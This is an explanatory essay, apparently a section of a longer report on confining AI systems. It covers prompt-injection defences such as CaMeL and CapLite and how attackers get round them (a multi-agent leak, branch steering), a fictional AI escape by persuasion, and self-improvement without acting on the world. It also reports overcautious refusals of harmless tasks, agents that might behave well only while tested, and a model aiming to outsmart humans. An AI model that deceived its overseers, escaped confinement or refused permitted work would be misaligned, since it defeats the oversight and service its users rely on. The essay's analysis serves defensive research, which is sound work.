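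A narrower restriction can have little effect on an agent's performance. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. In scores that R&D World collected, the two tie on OSWorld-Verified, and Fable trails by 0.3 points on a hard programming test and 3.7 points on a test of command-line work. Most of those tasks don't involve the restricted subjects, though, and a virologist would probably notice a much bigger difference.

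### Instructions hidden in an email

Most research on restricting agents' permissions is about stopping prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. If the hospital's AI answers patients' emails, an attacker might send it an email with instructions to forward the whole waiting list to a stranger.

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a defence called CaMeL in 2025. It separates planning from reading:

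1. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that sets out every step.
2. A second model reads the emails and picks out what the program asks for, such as the date a patient prefers. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of information came from, and can block a step that would send private data to the wrong person.

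CaMeL fixes the possible actions before the system reads anything an attacker could have written. A malicious email can contain a false date, but it can't add a step that forwards the waiting list, because the planner never reads the email.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured the drawbacks of this approach. They gave teams of agents 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, travel and office chat, and then made 949 attempts to hijack each model. They tested only the separation of planning from reading, without the optional rules about private data.

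| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that worked, no CaMeL | Attacks that worked, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack on GPT-4.1 but halved the amount of work the model completed. GPT-5.5 lost much less, 13 points, but no attack had worked on it even without CaMeL, so the restriction didn't make it any safer in this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, which is a good reason to accept the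 lost work even when known attacks fail.

Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test, and this partly explains its low scores. A second set had 112 professional tasks, such as finding which of a chiller's sensors would reveal an overheating compressor. On these, CaMeL cut GPT-5.5's score from 87.5% to 82.1% and Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.0%. More capable models tend to lose less, but Fable 5 is an exception here.

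Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan too early. Suppose the hospital's AI is moving an appointment and finds a note that the patient needs an interpreter. An unrestricted agent can book one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its planner planned for interpreters before the agent opened the record. Sometimes an agent also requested data from one period, received data from another, and carried on because the plan contained no check.

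Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way around CaMeL when several agents work together. In their example, a user asks the agents to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants. One agent fetches the records, a coordinator has them summarised, and a third agent sends the message. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the records to email everything to an outsider. The instruction doesn't reach the first two planners, but the coordinator pastes the summary into its instructions to the third agent. That agent's planner treats its instructions as trusted, so it adds the email to its plan.

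The data leaked even though all three agents followed CaMeL's rules. After the researchers made agents pass data separately from instructions, no attack succeeded on any of the five models, but GPT-5.5's score on ordinary tasks fell further, to 66.0%.

### Letting an agent write its own rules

CaMeL relies on the agent's own model to write a good plan, which is difficult for a small model running on a laptop. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 freely downloadable models, 13 of them small, with CaMeL and four other defences. In three of these, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the model also writes its own restrictions, such as a list of permitted actions or a plan that software then enforces. The fourth is CapLite, the researchers' own design, which uses fixed rules instead.

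| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

The models wrote rules that were both too loose and too strict. Progent's lists let some attacks through and also blocked legitimate work. With CaMeL, the mistakes mostly kept agents from finishing tasks rather than making them less safe, because a faulty program usually doesn't run. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of its attempts.

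CapLite sets its list of actions that change something, such as payments and messages, before it reads any outside data. It then allows an action on the list only if the user's request names the person, account or object involved. A payment can go through if the user says "pay £40 to account 1234", but CapLite stops and asks if the user says "pay the attached invoice", because the account number appears only in the invoice, where an attacker could have written it. Nobody was there to answer during the test, so these cases counted as failures and made up 8% to 12% of the total. Some could have succeeded if a person had answered.

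An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it does very little. DRIFT blocked every attack on four of the models, but those models completed fewer than 10% of their tasks while under attack.

Rules that protect only a few sensitive things seem to reduce an agent's usefulness much less. *LivePI* (2026) describes an agent built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source system, that had access to email, firewall controls and cryptocurrency wallets. Adding seven rules for these risks, such as reviewing or blocking access to wallet passwords, cut successful attacks to zero with little effect on 123 ordinary tasks. This fits the nail gun example, where a limit on a small part of the work barely slowed the whole job. But the researchers wrote the rules for risks they already knew about, and an attacker might target something the rules don't cover.

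### Using a computer without looking

An agent that sends email through a fixed command can plan most of its work in advance, but one that uses a mouse can't easily do so because where it should click depends on what is on the screen.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose planner had to write the whole plan without seeing the screen. A second model then looked at the screen and answered questions the planner had prepared, such as whether a cookie banner was in the way. Plans for desktop tasks needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with an average of about five calls and four branches for ordinary email and calendar tasks. In the desktop tasks, agents left roughly half of what the planner wrote unused.

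The researchers tried this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed when it was free to watch the screen. With the restriction, it completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. The first figure is the fairer comparison, but it probably exaggerates the loss, because an unrestricted agent would also fail some of these tasks on a second try. Five attempts are useful only if somebody can recognise a successful one and undo the damage from the others.

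Replacing the planner changed the results far more than replacing the model that looked at the screen, which made little difference. The best of nine planners tested on a smaller set of tasks completed 12 of the 17. Planners have improved since then, so this restriction probably reduces performance less now.

The restriction also leaves room for what the researchers call branch steering, in which an attacker can't add a step to the agent's plan but can trigger one that is already there. Most of the plans include a step for closing cookie banners, so an advertiser can get the agent to click on an advert by disguising it as a cookie banner. Foerster and colleagues tried two ways of cross-checking what the agent saw, and their attacks got past both.

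### How often do people say no?

An agent can ask a person about anything its plan didn't foresee, but this helps only if people refuse the bad requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the permission requests they see. This may be because nearly all the requests are harmless or because people have stopped reading them. A better test would mix in some requests that people ought to refuse, then measure how many they catch and how long they take.

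In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox so that it would ask for permission less often. The agent could work freely within set limits and had to ask only before going beyond them. In the company's own use, this cut permission requests by 84%. With fewer requests to review, programmers might read each one more carefully.

A sandbox replaces many approvals with one decision about the agent's limits, but those limits have to cover the right channels. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in July 2026, relays Anthropic's argument that a sandbox must restrict both files and network access. An agent with free access to one could use it to escape the limits on the other.

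CaMeL can also reduce interruptions. Its planner writes every step in advance, so a person can read the plan and approve it once. This works better for a five-step plan to answer an email than for a desktop plan with 40 branches, most of which will never run.

### Permissions in practice

The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents puts least privilege first among ten principles. The report recommends limiting an agent to the minimum permissions for its task and changing them when the task changes. For example, the hospital's AI might be able to edit bookings while it fills a cancelled slot, then lose that ability when it goes back to writing a memo.

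Some companies already restrict their agents in roughly this way. OpenAI's Codex coding agents run in isolated environments, with the network off by default and edits limited to the folder they are working in. China's industry ministry has told organisations not to let agents use administrator privileges. But the Singapore AI Safety Institute describes least privilege as "not yet an enforceable regulation", and much of the responsibility falls on whoever installs the agent. Someone who runs OpenClaw directly on a personal computer gives it all of their own permissions. Huawei's cloud business warns users against granting permissions with a single click to save time.

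Least privilege also shares a difficulty with CaMeL. Someone has to know what a task requires before the agent starts, but the agent often finds out only while working. If it can ask for more access whenever it gets stuck, people have to review its requests again. Otherwise, it will sometimes fail because it lacks a single permission.

### When the model is the attacker

All the attacks in these experiments came from outside, so blocking 13,915 of 13,935 attacks is no evidence that CaMeL would stop its own planner from causing harm. Xu and colleagues assumed that the user, the request and the tools could be trusted, and that the attacker controlled only the text the tools returned. CaMeL's design also assumes that its planner can be trusted. A misaligned planner could write a harmful program, and the software would run it unless a separate rule forbade one of the steps.

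CapLite would do somewhat better, because ordinary code makes the final check and the model's motives don't affect it. If the code has no exploitable flaws, even a misaligned model couldn't pay an account that the user hadn't named. The model could still misuse an account that the user had named. CapLite also doesn't restrict what the model writes in its messages, so a hospital AI under these rules could send the managers a misleading memo.

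In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz argues that limits added after training work only if the model can't get around them. He suggests choosing the model's weaknesses as carefully as its permissions. An assistant for drug research would need to know a lot of chemistry, but it wouldn't need skill in persuasion or the computer engineering required to copy itself elsewhere. Such weaknesses are easier to arrange in a specialist system than in a coding agent, whose job requires many of the skills that would help it escape. The agents behind the July 2026 break-in, for instance, were being tested on hacking.

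To reduce the risk from misaligned agents, Osogami (2025) proposes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that regulators limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person. Existing rules often depend on how much computing power developers use in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Osogami would limit actions instead because agents now get much of their ability from computing done after training. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators allow sequences of T. An agent with a good record at 20 actions could move on to 21.

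This has a practical advantage because an agent's actions are much easier to record than all their effects on the world. But regulators would have to decide what counts as one action. The proposal also assumes that short sequences of actions are a guide to longer ones. Osogami warns that advanced agents might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. If an agent waits until it has enough steps to do serious harm, its good behaviour over 20 steps is poor evidence of what it would do with 2,000.

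## How much can a confined system learn from little information?

Observation looks the easiest to control of the five things a box can limit, because an AI that sees only one spreadsheet should stay ignorant of everything else. Yudkowsky wrote a short story in 2008 to attack that expectation, and people still cite it to argue that a very intelligent confined AI could work out the outside world from very little information.

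### A message from slow aliens

In *That Alien Message*, humanity is the confined system. The average person has an IQ of 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second, timed so that the pattern is regular only from Earth. Each change carries one bit. The stars stop flickering after about a month and a half, when Earth has received 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or roughly half a megabyte.

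The pattern begins to repeat, approximately, at the 16,385th bit, so researchers lay the message out as 256 rows of 512 cells of 32 bits each. After some years of looking for theories that predict or compress it, they have two good ones. Either the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it shows a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change by fixed rules. To guard against theories that fit only the data they were built on, the researchers show gifted students just the first 32 rows and test how well the students' ideas predict the other 224.

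Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory but none of the leading automaton theories. The third grid shows how the objects' motion changes and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

The grids turn out to be frames of a video, sent by aliens who are running humanity's universe on a computer. Over a very long time, the humans learn to talk to the aliens and persuade them to provide internet access. They read the aliens' physics papers, then trick somebody into mixing some vials that arrive by post, which produces tiny machines that build better machines. The escape takes three days for the aliens from the first conversation, but half a billion years for the humans, who therefore think about 60 billion times faster. Vinge's prisoner, locked in a house, thought only a million times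 faster than the masters outside.

To escape, the prisoners need more than clever use of half a megabyte. They learn far more from the experiments in the aliens' papers than the aliens had, but they can read those papers only because their captors have by then widened the channel to include an internet connection.

In a passage about the real world in the middle of the story, Yudkowsky makes his best-known claim, that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory, explains gravity as a curving of space and time. Yudkowsky allows that the AI might rank it below Newton's theory, in which masses attract each other, but says it would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that the AI might guess general relativity from the first frame if it could see how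 a blade of grass bends.

### Forty bits and a trillion theories

The claim rests on the fact that one yes-or-no answer can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities. Forty answers can therefore pick out one of about a trillion equally likely hypotheses, because 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹². The first grid's 4,194,304 bits could in principle distinguish between a number of hypotheses that is over 1.2 million digits long. Finite data does limit what a mind can deduce, as Yudkowsky's critics say, but he is right that the limit is far above what a person learns from watching an apple.

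A yes-or-no answer provides a full bit of information only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Someone who has 100 equally likely theories and asks whether each in turn is the right one will usually hear "no" and learn very little. The first such question yields about 0.08 bits on average.

Hypotheses rarely start out equally likely either. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, which assigns a starting weight to every hypothesis that a computer program could express. Each extra bit of program length halves that weight. A theory that takes 100 bits more to write down than its rival therefore needs 100 bits of evidence in its favour to become as likely.

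Data provides that evidence only if the two theories predict different things:

odds after = odds before × P(data | theory A) / P(data | theory B)

Here P(data | theory A) is the probability of seeing the data if theory A is true. If both theories predict the same picture, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change, even if the picture contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky himself says that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with, and a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version.

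The argument also leaves out how much computation a search can take. With the one-time pad that Alice and Bob used against AIvan, an intercepted signal contains no information about the message, so thinking harder doesn't help. If they used ordinary encryption with a 128-bit key instead, a paragraph of encrypted English would almost certainly contain enough information to identify the key, because only one key would decrypt it into readable text. But there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

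Solomonoff induction needs infinite computing power, so no real system can carry it out. A superintelligence would presumably find shortcuts through many searches that people consider hopeless. But in the story, a civilisation has ten years to study each frame, while a boxed AI gets only the computing time its keepers allow.

### What three frames can show

In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal tried to show that the passage about the apple is wrong or at least misleading. The blogger read it as a claim about deduction. On this reading, three frames would lead the AI to think Newton's theory of gravity very likely, and one frame of an apple and one of grass would lead it to think general relativity fairly likely. That is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made, but many readers had understood him that way.

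titotal grants the AI a lot. From two frames of a slightly rotating apple, it could infer that objects exist and that space has three dimensions, because points near the middle of the apple move further across the picture than points near its edge. A third frame could reveal acceleration. After that, the returns diminish quickly. Frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first 20, and a 400-megapixel camera is no better than a toy one if somebody has left the lens cap on.

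The harder problem is that falling apples provide very little evidence about why they fall. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, yet two apples dropped side by side fall in parallel and don't visibly move towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, which would move each about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts to measure this kind of attraction in the 18th century.

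To explain the fall by attraction, the AI would have to suppose that something outside the picture is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. It could also explain the fall without such an object, by supposing that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

General relativity is even harder to detect. An apple that has fallen one metre is moving at about 4.4 metres per second, and the size of relativity's effects on its motion depends roughly on the square of that speed divided by the square of the speed of light:

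v²/c² = 2gh/c² ≈ 19.6 / (9 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶

That is about two parts in 10 quadrillion, or roughly an eighth of the width of a proton over a one-metre fall. If each pixel of the webcam covers a millimetre, the effect is nearly five trillion times smaller than a pixel. Averaging over many frames would help only slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. Starting from an error of one pixel, the AI would need over 20 quadrillion years of video at 30 frames a second to reduce the error to the size of the effect.

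Astronomers confirmed general relativity with much better instruments and much larger objects. Mercury's orbit drifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and light that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds (about a two-thousandth of a degree).

titotal ends with a trick. The two pictures in the essay, of an apple and of grass, came from computer graphics, and the software that drew them contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. An AI that confidently deduced either theory from those images would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

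### Replies to the physicist

Most of the commenters who disagreed with titotal argued that general relativity could rank high even without evidence from the apple. One pointed out that data fitting Newton's formula fits Einstein's theory just as well, so the frames give no reason to treat Newton's as the default. Newton's theory seems simpler to people partly because they learn about flat space first. For a mind thoroughly familiar with curved geometry, Einstein's equations fit on one short line. The commenter also distinguished laws that are simple to state from laws that are quick to simulate. A programmer making a video game would choose Newton's theory, or something cruder, for speed, but that is weak evidence of which laws govern the real world.

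titotal conceded part of this. General relativity does look natural to someone who already knows special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and light, and the experiments that support it. Einstein knew all that, but an AI with three frames would not. The commenter agreed, and said they weren't defending the three-frame claim itself.

Others thought an AI could learn more from the light in the picture than from the fall. They suggested that it might work out the laws of electromagnetism from shadows, colours and the bending of light in drops of water, and from those laws, relativity. titotal replied that a webcam records only three colour values at each point, far too few to reconstruct a spectrum.

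Another commenter said that the equations of general relativity might fit in less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes, so the images seem to hold more than enough information to identify the equations. But a hypothesis that predicts the images must specify more than the laws of physics, including that there is a camera, that it is near the surface of a planet, and that the planet has apples. Those details, which the commenters called bridge rules, probably take far more bits than the laws, though nobody in the discussion calculated how many.

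The most inventive reply was that the AI can learn from its own existence. Somebody built a camera and a computer, so the laws of physics must permit chemistry, living things and engineers, and most conceivable laws probably don't. The AI has this evidence before it sees the first frame. But using it would take an enormous calculation to work out which laws lead to engineers, and the video might still not show the real world, since the engineers could be showing the AI a cartoon.

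titotal's own spaceship example also helps Yudkowsky more than titotal allows. Einstein started towards general relativity by noticing that a person in a closed lift can't tell whether the lift is standing on Earth or accelerating through empty space. An AI that saw objects fall at the same rate and thought of an accelerating camera would be close to Einstein's starting point. To get further, it would need to learn that gravity pulls in different directions in different places, and a camera fixed in one room can't measure that.

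Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim may well be true, because a theory can be "under consideration" without any support from the data. A mind that had worked through all of mathematics would have general relativity somewhere on its list. But that also makes the claim less important than it seems. An AI can't rely on a theory to build something if many rival theories explain the same frames, and it can't rule out the rivals without observations that the theories predict differently. The prisoners in the story also needed such observations, and got them when the second grid arrived.

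The number of bits entering a box is also a poor guide to what the AI inside can learn. One uncompressed webcam frame of 640 × 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits. A physics textbook of a million characters, at roughly one bit per character, contains about a million bits, including Einstein's equations and the results of centuries of experiments. Withholding the textbook would do more to limit what an AI knows than withholding the webcam frame.

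### Sending a model back to 1911

Researchers have begun to test a problem like the prisoner's, using text instead of video. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity. Several teams have since tried versions of the idea, according to a Chinese newspaper's account of a *Nature* feature about these experiments (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*).

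This test is much easier than the one with the apple. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and measurements of an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. A model trained on their work would have most of the relevant facts but would still need to find the idea that connects them.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the public description of one version, gives its size as 3.29 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Hla trained it in four stages:

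1. It learned to predict 22 billion tokens of general text from before 1900.
2. It had further training on physics texts.
3. It learned from examples how to respond to physics questions.
4. It practised explaining experimental results that contradict 19th-century physics, and received rewards for its reasoning.

The contradictions included the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal in a way that wave theories of light can't explain. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. The model mostly failed. One of its answers about the photoelectric effect described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in packets. But it didn't develop the idea, and 张 reports that it more often imitated the language of old books than reasoned about the physics.

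Hla's help makes even the one good answer hard to interpret. He knew which observations had overturned the old physics and gave them to the model. A scientist in 1900 had to pick them out from many other puzzles, most of which had dull explanations. The lift is an even bigger hint, since thinking of it was a large part of Einstein's achievement.

The failures are not very informative either, because the model is weak. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave several historical models two sets of school-level multiple-choice science questions. Guessing would score about 25%.

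| Model | Text it learned from | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| Hla's GPT-1900 | Before 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The figure for Hla's model comes from the version that had only the first stage of training, and modern wording puts all the historical models at a disadvantage. Even so, a system that does no better than chance on hard school questions was unlikely to discover relativity. Its failure doesn't show that a much more capable model with the same library would fail too.

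### Talkie and the leaking past

Talkie is the largest model in the table with a historical cutoff. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and they call such systems vintage language models. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie scored lower than its twin on average, but removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did similarly well at basic language and arithmetic.

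Levine and colleagues then tested whether Talkie could learn something entirely new from a few examples. They showed it short programs in Python, a language invented about 60 years after Talkie's cutoff, and asked it to write others. With 100 attempts at each problem, it sometimes succeeded, but only by writing one-line programs or making small changes to the examples. In its best-known success, it was given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

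That achievement is modest but a fairly clean example of learning from very little. Talkie's training text contained no programs for digital computers, yet a few hundred characters of Python were enough for it to infer that undoing an addition takes a subtraction. Larger vintage models did better at the task than smaller ones, but all did far worse than models trained on code.

Keeping later writing out of the training text proved difficult. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a 1960 edition of a 1925 book may have a new introduction. Levine and colleagues built a filter to catch such documents, but Talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier, smaller version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. According to Nature's feature, the 1930 model could sometimes answer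 questions about the 1950s.

A few questions won't reliably reveal such leaks. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie, when asked whether there would be a second world war, said no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Someone who saw only that answer might conclude that the filter had worked.

Cleaning the text can also let in modern knowledge. Older software for turning scanned pages into text makes so many mistakes that a model trained on its output learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple corrections raise that to about 70%. Newer AI transcribers are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts. To make Talkie a better conversation partner, Levine and colleagues also used one of Anthropic's Claude models to score its replies. This shaped Talkie's style, and the smaller version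 ended up replying in bulleted lists.

Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, whose cutoff of 1913 is the closest to Hassabis's date. They were stricter about the later stages of training, and accepted an example answer only if its words came from a historical document, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". They then measured how well the model predicted the wording of descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Its predictions got worse for events after the cutoff, while the accuracy of an ordinary modern model's predictions stayed fairly level.

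But TypewriterLM's training text contains little of the scientific literature that Einstein used. The text is in English, mostly from the 19th century, and nearly 98% of it comes from one collection of digitised books. Papers from the Royal Society, the main scientific source, make up 0.13%. Much of the physics that led to general relativity appeared after 1900 in German journals. If the model failed to derive the theory, a lack of data would explain the failure at least as well as a lack of ability.

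Larger vintage models would make the test more meaningful. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues said they were training one at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They thought they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter Talkie as one of the largest historical models. All these vintage models are tiny compared with the systems that produced 2026's mathematical proofs, so nobody has yet run Hassabis's test with a model that had a serious chance of passing.

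### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Some researchers doubt that a bigger model would pass. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind separates three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from known rules, induction finds rules in many examples, and abduction invents an explanation that the examples don't contain. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data for induction and that today's language models have no mechanism for abduction. He thinks such a model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with the assumptions.

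An experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues lends this some support. They trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something useful about the orbits, but when the researchers examined what law of gravity it had learned, they found a different, incorrect law for each system. The model had far more relevant data than three frames of an apple and still didn't learn the short formula behind the orbits.

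A different design did better on a simpler problem. Nature's *A Chinese AI model taught itself basic physics* describes a system that searches explicitly for equations and saves useful concepts for later. Its developers gave it noisy data from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and pendulums. The system worked out the concept of velocity from positions and times, then used velocity to derive mass. The data suited this task because each experiment involved only a few objects and forces. titotal says a webcam can't provide data of this kind.

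Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap looks too strong as of late 2026. In May an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan called the result genuine conceptual progress, although it drew on ideas already in the literature. One expert found the construction in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture alien. These results show that AI can invent useful new concepts, but a mathematical problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the results don't show how much a system could infer about a physical world it has barely observed.

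### The prisoner has already read the library

In practice, companies train a model on a large share of what people have written before they restrict it. The confined model can therefore write out Einstein's equations without seeing a single frame of video, and it already knows a great deal about computers, hospitals and human psychology.

That knowledge is hard to remove. Luo and colleagues warn that when a modern model seems to foresee a historical event, it may only be showing "memorized hindsight". *Time Machine Experiments* notes that telling the model to answer as if it knew nothing after a certain date doesn't reliably help, especially when the later knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question.

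The bits argument becomes much more practical for an AI that has already read widely. Such an AI only has to work out which of many familiar situations it is in, and that can take very few bits, because it doesn't have to invent a theory of the world from its observations. The right 33 bits are enough to pick out one person among the world's eight billion. A gatekeeper who types a few paragraphs reveals much more than 33 bits, some of which will be evidence of the gatekeeper's native language, profession and mood.

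The same knowledge makes a restricted system more useful, because it reduces the number of observations the system needs. The hospital's AI, shown only last year's appointments, could recognise a queue for the scanner because its training text describes thousands of similar queues. But it would still need to be told facts about this particular hospital, such as that the scanner had broken down that morning or that a surgeon was about to retire.

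Developers who want a confined system to be truly ignorant of something, such as how its own containment works, would have to remove that information before training. Talkie suggests how hard that would be. Its developers tried to exclude events with well-known dates, but information about a world war still got through. Knowledge about security flaws or sandbox design has no convenient cutoff date, and a capable model might use the computer science left in its training data to reconstruct some of what developers removed.

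## How fast can a confined system improve without acting on the world?

Nobody has tested how long a sealed system would take to reach general capability on its own. The evidence comes from separate skills, and the times vary enormously. A sealed computer can learn to play chess at a superhuman level in an afternoon, but it can't find out that quickly whether a drug prevents strokes, however fast it thinks.

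How fast a confined system can improve in a field depends mostly on whether the box contains the means to detect wrong answers. In chess, those means are the rules of the game; in programming, a computer to run the code; in AI research, a large stock of chips; and in medicine, patients.

### Games with exact rules

In 2017 Google DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess and no human games to study. After four hours of playing against itself, it was better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. It needed two hours to pass the leading program for shogi (Japanese chess) and 30 hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol.

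These times were short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play the practice games. Four hours of their work would have taken a single chip more than two years. In the full nine-hour chess run, AlphaZero played 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

Self-play works so well in chess because the simulator is perfect. A simulated bishop moves exactly as a real one does, and the rules determine who has won, so what AlphaZero learned in the box also held in real games.

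A hospital could also build a simulator of its waiting list and let the AI try out millions of timetables overnight. But the programmers have to specify how often patients miss appointments. If they put in 5% and the true figure is 12%, more practice will only fit the timetable more closely to the wrong rate.

### Problems that a model sets itself

A computer can check answers in programming and formal mathematics, as it can in chess. But these fields have no opponent who gets stronger as the learner does, so something else has to supply problems of the right difficulty. In 2025 several teams had language models write their own problems.

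In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had one model both set and solve small programming puzzles. Some puzzles gave a program and an input and asked for the output. Others gave a program and its output and asked for an input, or gave examples of inputs and outputs and asked for the program. Ordinary software ran the code to check that each puzzle was valid and to mark the answers.

The model earned a reward for setting a puzzle according to how hard it was to solve:

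reward = 1 − s, if s is above 0, and 0 otherwise

where s is the share of attempts that succeeded. A puzzle that the model always solves earns nothing, and neither does one that it never solves. A puzzle that it solves once in eight attempts earns 7/8. As the model improves, old puzzles become too easy to earn much, so it has to write harder ones.

A model with seven billion parameters gained about 10 points on average across standard coding and mathematics tests after a stage of training that used no human-written puzzles. Its mathematics scores rose more than its coding scores, even though it had practised only on code. But the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, so the experiment shows how a confined system can build on what it knows and is much weaker evidence about one that starts from nothing.

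While working on a puzzle, a different model in the same project wrote that its aim was to outsmart "less intelligent humans". One odd sentence from a small model is very weak evidence of a real aim. Still, the software in the loop checked only whether the code was right, so it would have rewarded a correct answer whatever reasoning came with it.

The results get worse when the box has no reliable checker. *R-Zero* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) used one copy of a model to write mathematics questions and another to answer them, and treated the most common of several answers as correct for training. As the questions got harder, the share of those answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, though the model still improved over those rounds. AlphaZero never had this problem, because the rules of the game determined who won, however confident the player was.

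DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language whose kernel checks every step. For the hardest problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it generated large numbers of variations on each problem and trained on them before returning to the original. It solved three of the five problems outside geometry, but it took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six. People also had to translate the problems into Lean first.

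*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys this work along with programs that edit their own code. It finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that no study has established "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". It lists the quality of feedback among the main constraints, which fits the contrast between Lean and a majority vote.

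### A box with a data centre inside

AI research is the skill that matters most here, because a system that gets better at it could then improve at everything else. It also depends less on the outside world than most sciences do. Researchers have an idea, write code, train a model and check its score, all of which can happen on computers in one building.

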